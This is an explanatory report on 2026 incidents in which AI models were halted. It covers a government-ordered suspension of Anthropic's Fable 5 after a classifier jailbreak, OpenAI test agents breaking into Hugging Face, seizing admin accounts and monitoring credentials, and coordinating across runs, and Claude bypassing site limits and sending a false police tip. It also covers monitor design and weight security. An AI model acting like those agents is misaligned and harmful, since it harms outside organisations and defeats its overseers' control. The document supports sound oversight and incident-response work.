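In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to cut off every customer from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them. OpenAI, by contrast, had chosen to roll back GPT-4o, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the government had never before used export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad, to halt access to an AI model already in public use.

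### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled people, so Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 was available to everyone. It came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block any that look dangerous. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many harmless requests as well. The company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before the release, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

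Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times without hearing an objection, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The government had also tested Fable and approved its release, according to a person close to the company in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

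On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, told officials that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening or the next morning. The rest of the episode took place within about a day.

| Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| Friday 12 June, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
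| 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's letter arrives |
| 8:50 pm | Anthropic's status page announces the suspension |
| 9:26 pm | Amazon's cloud service posts a notice that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions |
| About 10 pm | Users lose access to Fable |

The 1 pm deadline comes from a source at Anthropic. The company gave the time of the letter in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The two notices survive in copies, one in Pulsetic's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026) and the other in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

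Senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend, and the company's engineers met officials almost every day at first. On 26 June Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for a list of American organisations. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day, more than eighteen days after it went offline.

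### Why everyone lost access

Lutnick required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that he had not ordered a general shutdown. Under American rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". The order therefore covered a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle as well as a hospital in London.

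The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. It already barred customers in China, but location is much easier to check than citizenship. When requests arrive through another company's software, Anthropic may not know the user's location or citizenship.

Even a good check would have missed some foreign nationals, and each one's access could have counted as a violation. Suppose ten million people in the United States use a model, 5% of them are foreign nationals, and the check catches 99% of those. It would still miss 10,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 5,000 people.

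Anthropic's controls were fine-grained in other respects. It could switch off two models and leave the rest running, give selected organisations access to Mythos, and block particular kinds of request. In 2023 OpenAI had blocked ChatGPT in Italy alone. But nobody had built a control that sorted users by nationality, and Anthropic had little chance of building one on a Friday evening.

Keeping a list of verified organisations is a more practical way to prepare for another such order than collecting identity documents from every user, which would be expensive and intrusive. The government eventually used such a list. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), the approval of 26 June covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, so they did not have to divide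 their security teams by nationality. If Anthropic had had a similar list ready on 12 June, it could have proposed keeping the most important users connected, though the government would still have had to agree.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, many of whom needed the models for their work. Nearly a week later, many staff still had little idea why the government had acted, according to New York Times reporting relayed by NDTV. The restriction also made it harder for the company to improve the model's safeguards, because foreign engineers could not legally use the model.

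Lutnick exempted Anthropic's foreign staff on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under the letter's wording, they could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for the next four days, but not Fable 5, the version meant for the public. An emergency order should exempt the people who have to fix the fault, whatever their nationality.

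### A dangerous model or a narrow bypass?

In the letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass, but Semafor couldn't establish what evidence the officials had. An Anthropic spokesperson told Semafor that the White House had never raised Chinese access with the company.

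The administration also accused Anthropic of not taking the problem seriously. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said that officials had asked Dario Amodei to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. Anthropic had itself publicised the danger when it held back an earlier version of Mythos as too risky for wide release. The security researcher Peter Girnus, quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), said that people will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

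Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and had exposed minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It said nobody had discovered a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour. The company doubts that any developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that if a narrow one justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The company had received only verbal evidence, and the letter didn't give details of the concern.

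On the technical question, the public evidence favours Anthropic. In the company's tests, less capable models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce Amazon's most worrying example, a demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. Katie Moussouris, who heads a security company, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. Neither source is fully independent, because Anthropic ran the tests and chose to show Moussouris the report, but the government has offered less evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.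 He gave no findings from that evaluation in the testimony that Seay reported.

Anthropic's results weaken the safety case for the order. Users who lost Fable moved to Opus 4.8, which could also do what Amazon had reported, so any danger from that behaviour remained. The order makes sense as a safety measure only if officials feared that someone would widen the bypass and reach abilities that Opus lacked. An administration official did tell Axios that no other model on the market had passed the bar set by Mythos.

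That fear was reasonable on Friday afternoon, when few people had seen the report and nobody could be sure how far the method would go. It could have justified restricting Fable for a day or two while independent experts checked, but it is a weaker reason for keeping the model offline for eighteen days.

Anthropic could also have taken the milder step of temporarily blocking all cybersecurity requests to Fable and leaving it running for everything else. This would have annoyed programmers, because ordinary debugging can look like security work, but it would have addressed the government's concern directly. It is one of the capability restrictions O'Brien and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to Sacks, officials asked for a repair or a withdrawal, and a repair takes longer than an afternoon. A company with a tested emergency filter could have offered them this restriction on the 1 pm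 call.

Politics made the dispute harder to judge. In February, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Some commentators saw the June order as further punishment, which Sacks denied. If the government had published a threshold beforehand, outsiders could have checked whether it was treating Anthropic like any other developer.

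### What customers lost

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people. Most could easily switch to Opus 4.8, which the order didn't affect. GitHub (2026), whose programming assistant Copilot offers models from several developers, suspended Fable the same day and kept Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. GitHub had added Fable only three days earlier, and companies couldn't use the model until an administrator switched it on.

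Going back to an older model also raised few legal problems at GitHub. Anthropic kept Fable users' prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for misuse, whereas Copilot's other Claude models were offered with no data retention. A customer forced to switch from one of those models to Fable might have needed its lawyers' approval first.

Security teams lost more, because they needed the cybersecurity abilities that Opus lacked. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said that many companies with access had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test their defences, and that they had only a limited time to do this before attackers mastered similar tools. More than a hundred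 technology and security executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, asked the government to lift the order, which was intended to keep hacking tools from adversaries.

The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and warned that when others control infrastructure, they can unplug it. A foreign customer can keep a second American model as a backup, but the US government may restrict that one too. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government asked OpenAI the same month to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A hospital abroad might therefore need a backup that runs on its own computers.

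Companies may not know which of their systems use a model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to search for the model in sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents. Some of these adopt the newest model automatically. Software that requests a withdrawn model by name gets errors until someone changes the name. The firm also warned clients to check their contracts, data rules and industry regulations before sending the same work to Opus. A company could do nearly all of this in advance by keeping a list of every connection and approving a substitute for each.

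The fallback model also needs enough capacity for the users who move to it. At 10:03 pm on the night of the shutdown, minutes after users lost Fable, Anthropic recorded elevated errors on Opus 4.8, according to an incident list from IsDown (2026). Opus had similar trouble earlier that week, so the users moving from Fable may not have been the cause. Customers switch immediately when a model is withdrawn, but the chips that ran it can't serve them until engineers load another model.

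### What changed before the models came back

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. When it blocks a request, Fable's users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the fallback now works for single requests as well as for a whole model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that assessment is right, the withdrawal looks unnecessary, because the old safeguards were already strong enough.

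The company also made four promises to the government:

- early access to important new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint research
- work on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account of the tests, Amazon's discovery would score low on at least the first criterion. With a shared scale, the two sides could have scored the discovery on 12 June instead of arguing over the word "narrow".

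Anthropic and the officials might still have disagreed about the measurements, since Anthropic had commercial reasons to choose a low score and the officials, who had already demanded a withdrawal, had reasons to choose a high one. An independent evaluator, such as Xiyue proposes for the first day of an incident, could have determined the score. The scale's top category is the only one for which Anthropic promises to start deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. That also looks like a late trigger, because Anthropic's example of the category is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. However, Anthropic is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

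Service resumed in stages. Fable returned first on Anthropic's own apps and API, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud platforms to follow. Until 7 July, most subscribers could use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable. Foreign members of Project Glasswing had to wait for Mythos while Anthropic continued to negotiate with the government.

In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick based the decision to lift the restrictions on BIS's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models. He didn't say what test the models had passed. Another developer in Anthropic's position would know that a better classifier and closer cooperation were enough once, but not whether both were necessary.

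### Export controls as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, in which BIS privately notifies a single company that it needs a licence for something it could previously export freely. The letter is one of the fastest legal tools the government has. It takes effect immediately, without a hearing or a published rule, and Kessler told Congress that it doesn't need the formal approval of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

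The restrictions on Fable may not have been lawful. Fable's users receive only its answers, not its weights or source code. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official guidance from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software from abroad isn't an export. Congress has been considering a bill that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS doesn't already have it. Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in particular countries to justify restrictions on people from every foreign country.

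The government's best argument may be distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on another model's answers. Enough answers could transfer much of the model's capability, so giving access might amount to a slow export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. Software companies may give foreigners in the United States compiled programs, the version a computer runs, without triggering the deemed-export rule, even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct the source code. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, leaving the question unresolved.

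Even if courts accept it, an export control is an odd way to stop a dangerous model, because it regulates who may use the model and not how the model behaves. If Anthropic had been able to identify foreigners reliably, it could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals who knew about the bypass. The shutdown was worldwide only because the company could not reliably tell which users the order covered. A developer with better identity checks could keep serving more of its customers under the same order, but the order would then do less to contain a model that was dangerous in anyone's hands.

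Critics in Congress objected to the secrecy. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply to everyone. The case helped prompt the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill to create a dedicated power to order shutdowns. The European Union already has powers to order a withdrawal.

Some experts feared that developers would share less with the government, since Anthropic had let officials test Fable and the model was withdrawn anyway. Anthropic instead promised officials earlier access, which may be what the administration wanted. An executive order of 2 June had invited developers to submit models voluntarily up to 30 days before release, and Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't submit them.

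### How fast it was, and how easy

The seven questions show where Anthropic and the government had to improvise.

| Question | June 2026 | What a plan could have added |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered action? | A partner's report of a jailbreak, followed by a legal order | A severity scale and an independent evaluator |
| Who decided? | The Commerce Secretary ordered the restriction; Anthropic made it worldwide | People on both sides with authority to agree on a milder measure |
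| What stopped? | All customer access to two models, and foreign employees' access | A rule for the remaining internal use |
| Who depended on it? | Security teams most of all; others could use Opus 4.8 | A list of essential users and spare capacity for the fallback |
| What happened to the weights? | Anthropic kept them and announced no special measures | Steps to take if the danger had been theft |
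| How did service resume? | In stages, after a new classifier, government tests and negotiations | Conditions for restoration, published in advance |
| Who checked? | CAISI tested the safeguards, and customers could see that the models were gone | Outside confirmation of what had stopped inside the company |

Anthropic announced the suspension about three and a half hours after receiving the letter, and users had lost access to Fable roughly an hour later. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, but it had to replace the model with another version. Anthropic could stop serving Fable without deploying a replacement because Opus 4.8 was already running.

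Anthropic could probably have acted faster. It believed the order was a mistake, had lawyers to consult and a public statement to write, and faced no attack in progress. Amazon's notice appeared 36 minutes after Anthropic's, which may indicate how long it took to reach partners, though the notices show when customers were informed, not when the model stopped. Five hours would be too slow for some emergencies; Knight Capital, for example, lost $440 million in less than an hour.

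Most of the other difficulties of a shutdown did not arise. The models did not resist, so engineers could use their ordinary controls. Nobody had stolen the weights, so Anthropic did not need to revoke the keys that protect them or search for copies. In its statements, Anthropic covered customers and foreign employees but did not say whether American staff or internal agents kept using the models.

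Customers had also had only three days to build on Fable, so few businesses could have reorganised around it by Friday. GitHub had offered it for agents that work unattended, and the shutdown may have interrupted some of them partway through a task. If the letter had arrived a year later, Opus 4.8 might no longer have been running, and customers would have had a year's worth of software to move.

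## Stopping models inside the company: the incidents of 2026

When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, it only had to cut off customer access. A month later, OpenAI had to stop models that it was testing internally after they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's customers noticed nothing. The company began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the decisive alarm. It took ten more days to find and shut down the last known version of the model mainly responsible.

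### Three alerts

OpenAI was testing the models' hacking ability and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure what they could do. One model was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use in a safer configuration. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

OpenAI's later technical report shows that the company had several chances to act earlier. In late May an internal team noticed agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up unusual activity, which responders traced to the hacking test, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. The report doesn't explain their reasoning. They may have expected a model taking a hacking test to behave like a hacker, and so taken activity that would be alarming elsewhere as a sign that the test was working.

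Another alert came on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents knocked out an internal service. This time responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage for investigators, revoked the agents' credentials and began deploying fixes. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Within about a day agents had reached the internet again, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

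Restarting the tests after two days was probably the most damaging mistake. OpenAI had repaired the faults it knew about, but it didn't have a full account of what the agents had been doing, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet realise that agents in separate runs were communicating with one another. O'Brien and colleagues had wanted an extremely high bar for bringing back a dangerous model.

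### Working out who was responsible

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, largely with its own AI tools. Its *Security incident disclosure* of 16 July 2026 described the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, the company didn't know at the time whose system it was and had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

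OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the attack with its own tests. A shutdown plan could require a developer to search its own logs whenever someone reports an attack by an unidentified AI agent. A successful search on 17 July would have let OpenAI act two days earlier.

The decisive alert came at 12:03 UTC on Sunday 19 July (5:03 a.m. in San Francisco), and responders began stopping the test at 17:37 UTC. In those five hours and 34 minutes, agents gained further access to OpenAI's own systems and obtained credentials for its security-monitoring tool. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July also came on weekends, so a plan that depends on senior staff being at work would have failed all three times.

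On Monday responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on another company's service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them and had seen traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation. The companies made the connection nine days after the break-in began and four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI told the public on Tuesday 21 July and later notified the owners of other services whose accounts its models had used.

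*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the incident as an example. However, a power to order a shutdown is useful only once somebody knows which company's model to shut down.

### What OpenAI stopped, and in what order

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the hacking test |
| 20 July | Blocked the test from running at all, cut its research workloads off from outside networks, and removed administrator accounts that models had created |
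| By 23 July | Reported that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, and locked down the weights |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference for the research model and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had seen little use |

The report of 23 July was therefore premature. OpenAI had related models and checkpoints in several places, and someone had to find each one. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed available to customers throughout, which was reasonable because the commercial version runs with the safeguards that were switched off for the test.

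OpenAI moved the research model's checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. It has given no general date for resuming work, because it approves each job separately and attaches conditions such as closer monitoring. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its new controls came "at the cost of research velocity".

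### Why internal use is harder to stop

A developer can cut off most customers by closing an app and an API. Models used inside the company are harder to stop because teams start them for training, testing, coding and research, often through separate systems. OpenAI was still building a tool to find and halt tests across the whole company when it published its report. Without such a tool, responders have to ask each team what it is running, and they can easily miss a checkpoint that hardly anyone uses.

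Internal agents also tend to have broader permissions. A customer's request normally ends when the answer arrives, but an agent with access to company machines can create accounts, change files and start other programs, all of which remain after engineers stop it. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts and began rebuilding a whole cluster. Part of the trouble on 19 July came from a different internal model, which benefited from what earlier agents had left behind, so stopping only the model that had attacked Hugging Face would not have been enough.

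The company also depends on the models for its own work, including investigating them. OpenAI used its models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure after the incident, and Anthropic had Claude review millions of records of Claude's own behaviour. If a developer stopped every internal model at once, its investigators would lose some of their best tools, but if it left them all running, they might be relying on a model with the same fault.

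Hugging Face reconstructed the attack with open-source models it ran itself. A frontier developer could similarly keep a well-tested model from another family on separate machines for emergencies.

Finally, people outside the company are unlikely to complain about an internal model. Users told OpenAI within days that GPT-4o was flattering them, but most people affected by an internal model don't know it exists. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems during hacking tests, and Fortune (2026) reported that none of those organisations had noticed.

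### Months before anyone was told

OpenAI notified Hugging Face quickly compared with other disclosures in 2026, such as its notice to the Australian government. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September.

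OpenAI sent its warning to an email address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken too long to reveal the breach, as ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reported.

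Anthropic had similar difficulty finding old incidents. It found its three July cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a task. In August, while gathering material to share with METR, staff came across transcripts that the scan had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth incident, from January.

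In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some belonging to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency.

One model had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent it on 18 July while inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

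| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | What the developer halted | When it told those affected | Delay from event to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | The test from 19 July, and the model family by 29 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare (OpenAI) | 19 June | By 12 August | Nothing listed before the notification | 10 September | 83 days |
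| Fourth hacking-test case (Anthropic) | January | August | Some training, reported on 1 September | By 9 September | More than 6 months |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 18 July | By 7 October | Live internet access for internal evaluations, announced on 9 October | 7 October | 81 days |

In the three slower cases, the tasks had presumably ended long before anyone found the problem, so a halt could only prevent a repeat. Most of the possible improvement lies in detecting incidents sooner, but faster notification would also help. In the Medicare case, up to 54 of the 83 days passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and at least 29 passed between the documentation and the email. A plan could shorten that second delay without better technology by setting a deadline for notification and listing a contact at each major government who answers at any hour.

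The Philadelphia case also exposes a gap in safety frameworks, which mostly tie safeguards to thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Haiku 4.5 is a small model that would cross few of these thresholds, but it could still mislead a murder investigation because it had access to a web form. A plan for internal use needs triggers based on a model's access and behavior as well as its capabilities.

### Faster ways to halt

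OpenAI's main remedy is to expand software that checks a model's written reasoning and actions for signs of deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a flag. The most serious alerts page people at any hour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the new rule, responders would need a reason to let a test continue, rather than a reason to stop it as they did on 27 June. If both steps work as intended, a halt should begin within about an hour, compared with more than five and a half hours on 19 July.

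Fortune (2026) described the pause as automatic, but OpenAI's technical report leaves it to staff. Software to end a test if nobody answered the page was still in development. OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. That may be true, but people had already received two alerts before the break-in, and they lacked a rule requiring them to stop and not resume.

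Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test or unexpectedly gains internet access. The classifier blocks the action and ends the task before anyone gets involved, then alerts a person. The company can tolerate some false alarms because ending one task causes little disruption, but halting a whole family of models is much more disruptive and calls for stronger evidence.

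Anthropic's search for old incidents suggests how common false alarms could be. After finding the January case, the company scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious, or one for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. A live classifier can be far more selective than this deliberately broad filter, but pausing research at every sign of internet access would still be impractical.

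Anthropic has also used broader halts. It paused some training after the earlier incidents and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In October it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026).

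Cutting a model's internet access is a useful step between ending one task and stopping the model. Tests that don't need the live web can continue, and a misbehaving model has fewer ways to harm outsiders. However, the suspension covers only evaluations, and Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, noted that some of the actions that prompted it happened in ordinary internal use. Staff who use Claude for research or coding often need it to go online, so the company would find it much harder to cut their access.

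| Question | OpenAI, July 2026 | Anthropic, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggered action? | A third security alert | A review of unintended actions by its models |
| Who decided? | Incident responders at first; OpenAI is still clarifying who may order a pause | The company |
| What stopped? | A hacking test, then a family of research models | Live internet access for internal evaluations |
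| Who depended on it? | OpenAI's researchers | Staff whose tests need the live web |
| What happened to the weights? | They went into restricted storage, and OpenAI began changing the keys | The suspension did not affect them |
| How does work resume? | Job by job, under new conditions | When the company can guarantee control of its agents |
| Who checked? | METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | Anthropic reported on itself, and briefed the White House |

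### Letting outsiders check

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. Anthropic redacted METR's later study of Anthropic's research pace much more heavily.

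METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results. It wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic found its own January incident only because it was preparing to show its records to someone else, which supports METR's position.

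Outsiders can't yet compare how developers plan to contain their own models. Guidelight looked at five leading developers in August 2026 and found that none had published a complete containment plan. Developers have a good argument for keeping some details private, because attackers could study a published plan and future models could learn from it. But a developer could safely publish who may order a halt, how quickly it must begin, which kinds of internal work it covers and how soon the company will warn anyone its models have harmed.

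## Securing model weights in an emergency: RAND's security levels and Anthropic's safeguards

In July 2026 OpenAI locked away the weights of a research model because of the model's own behavior. Developers more often worry that someone will steal a model's weights, because the thief could then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring.

### Five kinds of attacker

In its 2024 study of weight security, RAND defined five security levels based on which attackers a company at each level could probably stop. The researchers interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from cracking passwords to a military takeover.

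| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login and basic access controls |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, with monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access, and tools that make the weights hard to copy |
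| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first | A completely isolated network, except for weights in production use |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If each layer independently failed one time in ten, the chance of every layer failing would be 1% with two layers and 0.01% with four. Real layers are rarely that independent, since a thief with one administrator's stolen password may get through several.

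The experts mostly agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the upper ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5.

### Where developers stand

Eleven of the twelve safety policies that METR compared in December 2025 cover weight security. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and SL3 for those that greatly speed up AI development. It recommends SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, but only if the whole field adopts it. Microsoft promises to protect high-risk models against most criminal groups and insiders. Meta would protect its most dangerous models as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable", which would allow the company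 to decide that good security costs too much.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's scaling policy recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models reach the threshold for automating AI research, but doesn't commit Anthropic to this unilaterally. Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The protections it has described in detail are meant to stop most attackers, but not states that target the company specifically. Its target date for a broad set of security improvements is July 2027.

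Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for SL5 in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, with help from security staff at frontier developers. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Their design keeps weights in "enclaves" on a network with no outside connections, and each enclave must fit in a single facility. They want developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

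Six months would be fast for a project like this but far too slow for an emergency. Some of the work also depends on suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection, and that chipmakers take years to develop new security features. A developer that waits for a theft before choosing its chips and buildings will have to respond with whatever it already has.

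In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, without the matching physical security, to find out how much isolation would slow its staff. It now plans to run some inference systems in isolation soon.

### Anthropic's third safety level

Anthropic first used its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before it had determined whether the model needed them. The level includes more than 100 security controls, and Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes some of them.

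Under two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The access expires automatically. In an emergency, responders can stop approving requests, so that fewer people can reach the weights as existing permissions expire. Responders can also cancel permissions that haven't expired yet.

Anthropic also compartmentalises access, so someone who breaks into one part of the company can't reach everything. Its 2024 plans for ASL-3 described role-based permissions and research tools that let staff work with a model without accessing its weights. It also planned to plant fake weights. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open them, so an alarm triggered by opening one is much stronger evidence of a thief than an unusual login.

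Anthropic acknowledged it still had to reduce the number of exceptions to these controls. An emergency plan should list every exception, because a thief will look for them.

### How an outbound limit buys time

Anthropic considers its limit on outbound data the most unusual of the ASL-3 controls. Weights are very large, while most of what needs to leave the machines that hold them is small. A cap on the flow of data therefore hurts a thief much more than it hurts ordinary work. If a file has size S and data can leave at a rate r, copying the file takes

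t = S / r

A thief copying a terabyte (10¹² bytes) at 10 megabytes a second needs 10¹² / 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. At 100 kilobytes a second, the same theft takes about 116 days.

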